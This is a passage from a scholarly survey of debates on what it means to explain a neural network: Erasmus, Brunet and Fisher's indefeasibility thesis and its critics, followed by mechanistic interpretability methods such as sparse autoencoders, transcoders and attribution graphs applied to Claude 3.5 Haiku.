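One could fix the scheme by assigning roles for each task instead of each system. The useful category would be something like "patient deciding whether to see a doctor", which is close to what Suresh and colleagues proposed. But a developer could then no longer list the stakeholders in advance, because the users of a general-purpose model choose the tasks.

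## Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher on why complex networks are still explainable

Zednik deliberately left the word "explain" ambiguous so that it could cover whatever each stakeholder needs. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher wanted to define it precisely in *What is Interpretability?* (2020, in print 2021). Philosophers of science had been working on explanation since the late 1940s, and the three thought computer scientists were now repeating that work. They argued that deep networks are already explainable under existing philosophical accounts, however complex the networks are, but that people still lack an understanding of them. Most of the paper's examples are medical.

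Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher dispute the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate networks tend to be complex, and many authors assume that complexity makes a network harder to explain. If people also need an explanation to judge whether a system is trustworthy, then it becomes harder to judge a diagnostic system as its accuracy improves. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher found this odd, since accuracy should presumably count in a system's favour.

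### Four accounts of explanation

An explanation has something to be explained, the *explanandum*, and something that explains it, the *explanans*. Philosophers disagree about what the explanans must contain and how it must connect to the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues use four of these philosophers' accounts.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the *deductive-nomological* account in 1948. On this account, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs. For example, a steel ball's movement across a table is explained by the law that magnets attract ferrous metals and the fact that somebody has brought a magnet close.

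Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel added the *inductive-statistical* account in 1965. In this account, the premises make the fact being explained probable but don't guarantee it. For example, a patient's mutated BRCA1 gene, together with the statistics on such mutations, can explain why she has breast cancer.

In Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account (1984), an explanation shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. A causal process, such as a sound wave, carries its structure continuously through space and time. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other. Noise cancellation works because a sound wave interferes with an inverted copy of itself.

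The *new mechanists*, a group of philosophers who started publishing around 2000, explain a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities that regularly produce it, with no gaps between start and finish. Their explanation of how a cell makes a protein would begin with messenger RNA binding to a ribosome, go through each later step, and end with the release of the protein.

### The four accounts applied to a breast scan

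The main example is a network from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital that rates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. It is a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 17 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 of the mammograms for training and 8,977 for testing. The network's ratings matched those of experts on 77 per cent of the test images using four density categories, and on 87 per cent using only two, dense and not dense. In clinical use the figures were 90 and 94 per cent.

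A deductive-nomological explanation of one rating would list all the weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The rating follows from these by arithmetic. Erasmus and colleagues also list the output among the premises. This must be a slip, because a deduction that assumes its conclusion is trivial, and this one is valid without that premise.

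The inductive-statistical explanation has a different explanandum. It uses the training procedure and training data to explain why the network's ratings are usually right, so it doesn't explain why a particular scan got its rating.

A causal-mechanical explanation describes how the image enters the first layer and how signals pass between the units until the network outputs a rating. A new mechanist would describe much the same process in terms of parts (units and layers) and activities (signalling), but could also choose another level, such as the electronic circuits. Explanations of this kind usually stop at a level that the field regards as unproblematic. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher stop at the units and layers, because nothing suggests that the ratings depend on quirks of the hardware.

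### Why complexity does not defeat an explanation

Their *indefeasibility thesis* is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. One can set out the whole argument like this:

1. Whether something is an explanation depends only on the explanans, the explanandum and the connection between them.
2. Adding detail to the explanans makes it more complex but leaves that connection in place.
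3. So added complexity does not stop an explanation from being one.
4. Each of the four accounts supplies explanations of neural networks.
5. So a network remains explainable however complex it becomes.
6. Understanding also depends on the person, and complexity can defeat it.
7. So if accuracy has a price, people pay it in understanding and not in explainability.

The second step is easiest to see with deduction. Suppose a law $L$ and some observations $E$ entail the explanandum. If we replace $L$ with several more detailed laws that jointly entail $L$, the explanandum still follows. A physicist could explain the steel ball's motion by friction, the magnet's initial distance and the laws of motion. The explanation would be harder to follow, but it would still be a deduction from laws. The same applies to mechanistic explanations, since a mechanism with a thousand more parts is still a mechanism.

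The thesis covers only added complexity. Someone who says that salt dissolved because it was "hexed", and all hexed salt dissolves, has added an irrelevant detail, the hex. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an irrelevant addition makes an explanation much worse, but they think it is still an explanation. They think the complexity of accurate networks is different because all of it is relevant.

Statistical explanation fits the thesis less well. Suppose a network agrees with experts on 90 per cent of scans, but on only 40 per cent of those from one old machine. The 90 per cent figure can explain why it agreed with them about a particular scan. If we then learn that the scan came from the old machine, the premises become more complex and the probability falls to 40 per cent. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher would call this a less successful explanation. But when they introduced the account, they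 said that the BRCA1 mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if the probability of cancer given the mutation were lower. By that standard, the new fact defeats the explanation, but because it lowers the probability, not because it makes the premises more complex.

For the sixth step they rely on recent philosophical work on understanding. Most of these philosophers agree that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and meeting some further condition. Henk de Regt, for example, requires that the theory be intelligible to the scientist, who must be able to recognise roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Others say the person must "grasp" the explanation. On either view, an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not.

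### Interpretation as a second explanation

If networks have explanations that people cannot understand, the remaining task is to turn those explanations into ones that are easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues call this interpretation, and they call a network interpretable if someone can do this for explanations of it. They classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation is *total* if it changes the explanans, the explanandum and the connection between them. For example, a reader may not know what the variable $v$ means in an explanation that uses it throughout. Replacing $v$ with what it stands for, such as tissue that looks white on the scan, changes every part of the explanation. A *partial* interpretation keeps at least one part. Usually it gives the same explanandum a new explanans, but it could also keep both and connect them with a shorter proof. Because a total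 interpretation changes the explanandum, it is unclear why understanding the new explanation should help with the original. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher answer that the two explanations must be suitably related, for example because one approximates the other.

An explanation is *local* relative to another if it covers only some of the same cases. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input:

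$$h(x) = |x|$$

This explains why the inputs −1 and 1 both give 1. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use a simpler function, $f(x) = x$, which agrees with $h$ on all of them. The simpler function must be a restriction of $h$. The function $x^2$ also gives the right output for the input 1, but anyone who used it to explain that output would be wrong about the input 2. Methods such as LIME and SHAP look for such local explanations, and usually approximate the original function as well.

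An *approximate* interpretation replaces the network $f$ with a more understandable function $g$ whose outputs are close to it, for instance by keeping this quantity small:

$$\int_X (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$$

An *isomorphic* interpretation has the same structure as the original but a more familiar form, like a translation into a language the reader knows. Someone who understands a sentence in English may not understand its Finnish equivalent, which is why translations are useful.

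Both ideas apply when researchers distil a network into a decision tree. They generate many inputs, record the network's outputs, and train the tree to reproduce them. Because they can generate unlimited data, they can make the tree match the network as closely as they want, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large. Limiting its size makes it less accurate.

Trees can grow quickly as the number of inputs rises. Suppose one unit of a network averages ten inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, and an ordinary tree, which tests one input at a time and gives a fixed number at each endpoint, must stay within 0.05 of that average. With only one input, the tree would need ten endpoints. Each further input multiplies that number by ten, so the tree needs ten billion endpoints for ten inputs.

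Erasmus and colleagues similarly conclude that as a tree matches the network more closely, the benefit of simplifying disappears, and the only advantage left is that people find trees familiar. They also object to the assumption that only simple or linear models are understandable, because some users may do better with a complex model of a kind they know.

### Prasetya's objection from unification

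Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that complexity does not prevent explanation on the four accounts but adds a fifth, Philip Kitcher's, which holds that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a template with blanks and rules for filling them. Newton's laws have blanks for masses, positions, velocities and forces, and the same template covers planets, projectiles and tides. A theory explains more if it needs fewer patterns, covers a wider range of phenomena, and has stricter rules for filling the blanks. The last condition excludes templates like "if A then B; A; therefore B", which fit almost anything.

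On this account complexity does matter, because every extra kind of premise makes a theory less unifying. Prasetya considers the breast-density network. Its rules are strict, since only numbers that represent pixels can fill the blanks for the input. But its conclusions are all about breast images, and its premises include every weight. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. He rejects the trick of joining them into one very long premise. He concludes that the network has no unifying explanation unless somebody finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow.

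His way of counting is open to question. Kitcher counted templates, and a network needs very few of them. One would state the calculation each unit performs. The weights fill in its blanks, as the masses of the planets do in Newton's case, and the same template applies to every network built from such units. Counted this way, a network unifies quite well. But the template works equally well for a network that relies on the tissue and for one that relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, so this kind of unification would not help a radiologist who wants to know which one she has.

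Prasetya also faults the network because its outputs cover only breast tissue. That would matter if the network were supposed to explain breast tissue, but here the aim is to explain the network itself. Knoks and Raleigh warned that authors easily move between these two aims.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, conceded that omitting Kitcher had left a gap. They replied that a derivation that unifies less is still an explanation, only a less impressive one. On Kitcher's account all explanations are deductions, and Prasetya had agreed that complexity does not harm deductions. This answer greatly weakens Kitcher's account. He wanted membership in the best-unifying set of derivations to separate explanations from mere deductions, such as the one about hexed salt. If a derivation only has to belong to some set that unifies a little, the account excludes hardly anything.

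Their other, better reply is that Kitcher's standard applies to whole theories, so one should apply it to research on neural networks rather than to one network's weights. Gradient descent features in the analysis of many different systems, and the ResNet-18 architecture can sort images into over 1,000 categories. Methods of interpretation also unify, since researchers can distil many different networks into trees. Still, a method that works on many networks need not give them a common explanation, because the trees distilled from ten networks could have nothing in common.

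### Does an explanation have to suit its audience?

Pragmatists such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein hold that what counts as an explanation depends on the context in which somebody asks for it. Räz gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can mean why Adam ate it and not somebody else, or why he ate an apple and not some pie. Similarly, a radiologist may want to know why the network rated a scan as dense when it rated last year's scan of the same patient as fatty. The full list of weights and pixels contains the information needed to answer this question, but does not indicate which parts of it are relevant.

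Erasmus and colleagues reply that one can choose the type of explanation to suit the context without making the context part of the definition. They also argue that the objection confuses explanation with understanding. Even if understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that an explanation requires understanding. Students, for example, often learn an explanation before they understand it.

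The logic is correct, but it does not refute the pragmatists. They hold that an explanation must be able to produce understanding in its audience, and they have separate reasons for this rather than inferring it from the claim that understanding requires an explanation. The student example does not settle the matter either, because somebody understands the explanation in a textbook, while nobody understands the list of 11 million weights in that way.

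Räz takes a position in between. He thinks an explanation has to be something people can grasp in principle, perhaps after scientific training, so the entire history of a model that led to an output is not an explanation. But he rejects the radical view that the person asking can decide freely what counts as an answer. If an applicant asks which changes would have got her the loan, the answer has to describe the model's actual decision boundary.

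### Páez on truth and successful use

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, calls the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever causes the output, known or unknown, since every output has causes. Erasmus and colleagues agree, and they reject the idea that explanations are things in the world because it would make networks explainable only by sacrificing relevance to what people ask for. They mean explanations that scientists can write down. In that sense, Páez argues, the claim is false because nobody can write down a true explanation of a deep network.

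One of his reasons is mistaken. He says that no one can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would give the same predictions. The training data do not determine a unique set of weights, but developers do not have to infer the weights from the data, because they can open the file that stores them. The problem is real for people outside the company, who can often only submit inputs and see the outputs.

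His point about laws is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general and said that a long conjunction of facts about particular things does not qualify. A description of one trained network looks like such a conjunction. One could repair the explanation by treating the weights as particular facts and using general laws about how computers carry out instructions. The output would still follow, but the same laws would explain the output of a spreadsheet, so the repair would preserve the form of the explanation without adding anything people wanted to know.

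Páez also denies that networks have causal or mechanistic explanations, arguing that their processes are mathematical and that talk of signals is only an analogy. This seems too strong, because a running network is a physical process in a computer, and changing a stored number changes what happens next. When Bau and colleagues switched off the tree units in an image generator, the trees disappeared from the pictures. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers normally study a mechanism this way, altering one part at a time to learn what it contributes. The paper also warns that redescribing a language model as matrix multiplication cannot settle questions about its causal mechanisms.

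The most damaging criticism, which concerns interpretation, is that Erasmus and colleagues require an explanation to map accurately onto the world yet count approximate models as explanations. Páez points out that a simplified stand-in for a network is always partly false. If a small decision tree gives 0.7 where the network gives 0.75, the network's output does not follow from the tree. One could make the explanation true by adding a premise about the error and weakening the conclusion. For example, if the two never differ by more than 0.1, it follows only that the network's output lies between 0.6 and 0.8. But people who distil a network usually know how often the tree agrees with it on test data, which does not guarantee anything about a particular case.

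Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and aim for "understandable AI". In his view, a person understands a system if she can use her knowledge of it successfully, for example to say what would have happened if the input had been different, or to repair the system, profit from it or game it. A simplified model only has to be what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "true enough" for such purposes. A practical advantage of this view is that researchers can test whether somebody understands.

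The test needs some restrictions. An engineer can answer any question about what a network would do with a different input by running it, even if she has no idea how it works. De Regt's requirement that people see what follows without exact calculation would exclude her. The result also depends on which questions the test includes. Someone who thinks a lender's model uses postcodes, when it uses income, may predict its decisions well until an applicant moves house without a change in income. An approximation that is true enough for predicting decisions can therefore be badly wrong for advising applicants.

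### Does listing every weight explain anything?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the complete record of a network's calculation on an input the "straightforward explanation", and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the input produces the output. They accept it as a valid explanation because it refers to real parts of the network, gives every causal step and makes testable predictions. But they do not think it is a good one, because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately, uses no general principles and predicts nothing new.

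Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold a similar view to Erasmus and colleagues, who also distinguish being an explanation from being a good one. But Erasmus and colleagues treat the quality of an explanation as a matter of psychology, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that virtues such as simplicity make an explanation more likely to be true.

The full list is also flawed for any audience because it includes weights that made no difference to the output. In the small network that computes "one or the other, but not both", the −2 is such a weight for three of the four inputs. In a large network, many units are inactive for a given image, and the exact values of the weights leading out of them don't affect its rating. Erasmus and colleagues deny that the complexity of networks is irrelevant in the way that a hex on salt is. They are right about the network's behaviour as a whole, since the −2 matters when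 both inputs are 1, but wrong about single outputs, which are what their deductive explanations cover.

So the thesis holds because its definition of explanation is undemanding. If any sound deduction from laws and facts is an explanation, then a list of weights explains a rating, however long the list is. Räz remarks that fitting the deductive-nomological form is not useful in itself, because philosophers have long known that bad explanations can fit it too. People who ask for explainable AI want to know which facts made the difference, and the list does not show this. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher complained that treating explanations as things in the world made networks explainable but sacrificed relevance, and the same complaint applies to their own example.

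The thesis is still useful as a correction to the mistaken claim that a network can be too complex to have an explanation. The information needed to explain its outputs is available, at least to people with access to the model. The difficulty is selecting and simplifying that information without making it false.

### Four ways of using the same words

The papers by Lipton, by Montavon, Samek and Müller, by Zednik, and by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher use "interpret" and "explain" differently enough that they would describe the same object in different terms:

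| | To interpret | To explain | A list of every weight | A heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A loose term for several ideas, including transparency and post-hoc explanation | To give useful information about a model, perhaps without showing how it works | Does not make a large network simulatable | A post-hoc interpretation |
| Montavon and colleagues | To translate an abstract concept into something people can look at or read | To collect the input features that contributed to one decision | Neither an interpretation nor an explanation | An explanation |
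| Zednik | No special meaning; his goal is transparency | To cite elements that account for the output, chosen to suit the person | A legitimate explanation that few people can use | An answer to a what-question |
| Erasmus and colleagues | To turn an explanation into a more understandable one | To connect an explanans to an explanandum | An explanation | The result of a local, approximate interpretation |

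Some of their disagreements disappear when the terms are replaced with their definitions. When Lipton denies that a large network is simulatable, he means that nobody can work through its calculation in a reasonable time. This is true, and so is Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's claim that the network is explainable, by which they mean that its output follows from its weights and input. Zednik also disagrees with them less than it seems, since all four accept the list of weights as an explanation and agree that it is useless to most people.

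Other disagreements remain even when the terms are translated. Montavon and colleagues leave a network's inner workings aside, whereas a causal or mechanistic explanation has to describe them, so it matters in practice which kind of explanation an engineer asks for.

Páez also disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues about whether a person can understand a network through a partly false description. Suppose a doctor knows the breast-density network only through a small tree, which disagrees with it on one scan in ten. Páez would say that she understands the network if the tree lets her use it well. Erasmus and colleagues hold that she cannot understand something without an explanation of it, and by their standard of accuracy the tree does not explain the ratings it gets wrong.

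## Explaining a network by its internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding its internal parts and intervening on them to show what they do. They aim for the kind of explanation that the new mechanists describe, in terms of organised parts and activities. The parts are usually structures that formed during training, rather than the units and layers that the developers laid out.

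### Why separate explanations may not add up

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe most work on explainable AI as "divide and conquer", in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a situation. This often works. LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better, and a counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what to change. But Kästner and Crook argue that such explanations, however many there are, don't explain how the whole system works, and that without such an account nobody can predict what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions. They think safety requires such an account. The European Commission's proposed AI Act, for example, called for the people who oversee a high-risk system to fully understand its capacities and limitations.

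CLIP is a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap would highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it rather than on the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

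This supports a weaker claim than the one Kästner and Crook make. The neurons explained one kind of failure, but not how CLIP works as a whole. Someone could also have found the failure by testing labelled objects, although they would need some knowledge of the neurons to see why that test is worth running.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies three strategies from the life sciences to deep networks. *Decomposition* breaks a capacity into simpler ones, *localization* assigns each of these to a part of the system, and *recomposition* rebuilds the system from its parts to check the account.

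Chris Olah and colleagues had already used all three on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five convolutional layers and sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines and for curves. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve neurons to the input. Simple edge filters fed into neurons for short lines, which fed into neurons for longer lines and rough curves, which fed into the curve neurons. Such a group of connected parts is called a circuit, and this one has about 50,000 parameters.

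To check that the neurons were detecting curves in general and not particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves and found that they responded whatever the colour or filling. Finally, one researcher set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's description, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. This is good evidence that the description is detailed enough to produce the behaviour. But the description covers only the early layers of an image classifier, and Kästner and Crook offer the work as a proof of principle.

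### More features than units

Single neurons are harder to interpret in language models because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed mixture of the neurons' activities.

Two units are enough to show how this could work. Suppose they have to represent three features, with these directions:

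- $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$
- $d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- $d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

If only the first feature is present, the units' activities are (1, 0). A later layer reads off a feature by multiplying the activities by that feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. If the first two features are both present, the activities are (0.5, 0.87), and the result for each of them is 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and the layer represents nothing. The scheme therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that few are present at once. It also makes the first unit hard to interpret, because its activity depends on all three features. A layer with thousands of units has room for very many directions that barely interfere with one another.

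A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover such directions. It turns the activity $x$ of a layer into a longer list of feature activities $a$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$a = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. In the simplest version, training minimises

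$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalises the use of many or strongly active features. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and label the feature accordingly, for example as "Texas".

This objective does not measure whether features are meaningful. In the two-unit example, the autoencoder can describe the activity (0.5, 0.87) using the first two features at strength 1 each, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or using one new feature that points in that direction, with a penalty of $\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly. If the first two features stood for "red" and "triangle" and often occurred together, training could therefore favour a single feature for "red triangle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,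 point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and that they are directions.

### From features to an attribution graph

Features show what information a layer contains, but not how the network uses it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a method for tracing the steps between features. Besides attention layers, a transformer has multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The method replaces the MLPs with a *transcoder*, which predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activity. The transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the MLPs' calculation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on models with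 up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^\ell$ the predicted one, training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

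The tanh function levels off, so a very active feature costs little more than a fairly active one.

For any given prompt, the researchers then make two adjustments. They add an error node wherever the prediction differs from the real output, and they hold the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt. The influence of one feature on another is now just a product:

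$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its total weight on the later one. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It then contributes 2 to the later feature's input, and if everything else contributes 1, "Texas" accounts for two thirds of the total. The features and their influences form an *attribution graph*, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes weak connections, and researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

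### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model output "Austin". It may have identified the state first or just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained two routes to "Austin". In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

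The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

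The last result is the most persuasive, because we would not expect a model that had only memorised the pair "Dallas, Austin" to give California's capital. It also meets a condition that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activity to represent something, it must carry information about that thing, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the pattern misrepresent, as when the model treats Dallas as if it were in California.

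The experiment does not show how much of the normal answer depends on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the suppressed features to negative multiples of their usual activity, which is far from normal operation. Their technique also held the earlier layers fixed, so some internal effects had to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

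They used the same approach to study rhyming. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a word or the transcoder had missed the features. The method is therefore better at showing that a mechanism is present than that it is absent, which limits its use for ruling out dangerous mechanisms.

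### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model was doing.

Some of the loss occurs when features replace the MLPs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with features, without the error corrections. The resulting model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

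With the corrections, the output always matches, but the error nodes are unexplained. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues give as representative, features and input tokens supplied 80 per cent of the influence on the nodes that mattered, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The second figure is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If each of two steps is 80 per cent explained, the pair is only 64 per cent explained. Removing weak connections reduces the explained share further. In a graph for an acronym, it fell from 87 to 70 per cent when the graph was cut from 236 nodes to 55.

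A graph can also match the original model's output and still predict the effects of changes badly. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

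The fixed attention patterns leave a different kind of gap, since the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. This gap can hide the central step of a computation, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the French opposite of "small". The model's "antonym" features seemed to work largely by changing where attention went, which the graph could not show. The researchers described the case as a kind of counterexample to their method.

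Other groups can now check the method on models with public weights. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, one software library supports models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the research group EleutherAI has released another. The startup Goodfire has also rebuilt the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*.

### What would make such an explanation correct

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must explain the model itself, rather than a larger system that also includes something such as a search tool. It must be *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, going from cause to effect without gaps. And it must be falsifiable. The Dallas graph is clearly falsifiable, because the model might not have answered "Sacramento". It is only partly causal-mechanistic,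 because it contains error nodes and leaves attention unexplained.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. If an explanation of a calculator gets every sum right but uses a different method from the calculator's, it is only behaviourally faithful.

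Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is a unique ideal explanation to be faithful to. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were not roughly true. Similarly, they argue, a network that predicts new cases well must have captured real structure in the world, and an explanation that predicts the network's activity well at every layer has probably captured the network's structure.

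Even if the argument shows that there is real structure, it does not show that only one description fits. In the two-unit example, "red and triangle" and "red triangle" both match the activity exactly, so both pass the test of explanatory faithfulness at that layer. The full list of weights passes it at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a further condition to choose between such descriptions, and they do say that a good explanation must compress. But they also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a single ideal explanation.

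Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a decomposition of a network should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They reject the search for "the One True Decomposition". Researchers have found that larger autoencoders split one feature into several narrower ones, and many treat this as a defect. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the true one.

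This seems right about levels, but choosing one is difficult for some purposes. An auditor who finds no feature for deception needs to know whether the model lacks one or whether this autoencoder has divided the model's activations into different features.

One proposed test, *causal abstraction*, allows for several levels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding a circuit from interpreting it, and discusses causal abstraction as a standard for interpretations. A researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The algorithm is a faithful description if changing a variable has the same result as changing the matching part. For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm could be "find the state, then look up its capital". Setting the state to California makes the algorithm return Sacramento, and the matching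 change in the model had the same result. The field has not adopted this or any other standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field still share no formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

A network can contain several circuits, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose three units all detect dogs, and the network answers "dog" if at least one of them is active. Deleting any two units leaves every answer unchanged, so there are three equally good minimal circuits, each consisting of one unit. Deleting any single unit also changes nothing, which could lead a researcher to conclude that none of them matters.

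In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's behaviour can have more than one mechanistic explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. Larger networks leave more room for such alternatives, although researchers can also test a larger network on a wider range of inputs, which may rule out some of them.

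Better experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Deleting the three dog units in every combination would similarly reveal their redundancy, but this method is difficult to apply to larger networks because even 20 parts have more than a million combinations.

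Networks can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues describe work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who found that when they removed attention heads from language models, later parts made up for some of the loss, though how much varied with the input. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the deleted part. To establish what a part does, Hu and colleagues recommend first stating its supposed job and predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. The researchers in the Dallas experiments partly did this by fixing their labels and groupings before they measured the effects.

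The tool used to trace a circuit can bias the resulting explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a case on a prompt about Copenhagen. Separate transcoders for each layer showed features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version hid this interaction.

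Because the tool tends to shorten chains, it is unlikely to have added a false step through Texas, but it could have produced some of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

A description may also be stable at one level and not at another. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. Similarly, separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features but the same larger subspaces containing them. This suggests that researchers should have more confidence in a description of the algorithm, such as "the model finds the state first", than in any list of the features involved.

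### What a feature label claims

Williams and colleagues distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its *content*, which is what the direction represents. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, so they can easily go from finding a direction to claiming that the model has a concept.

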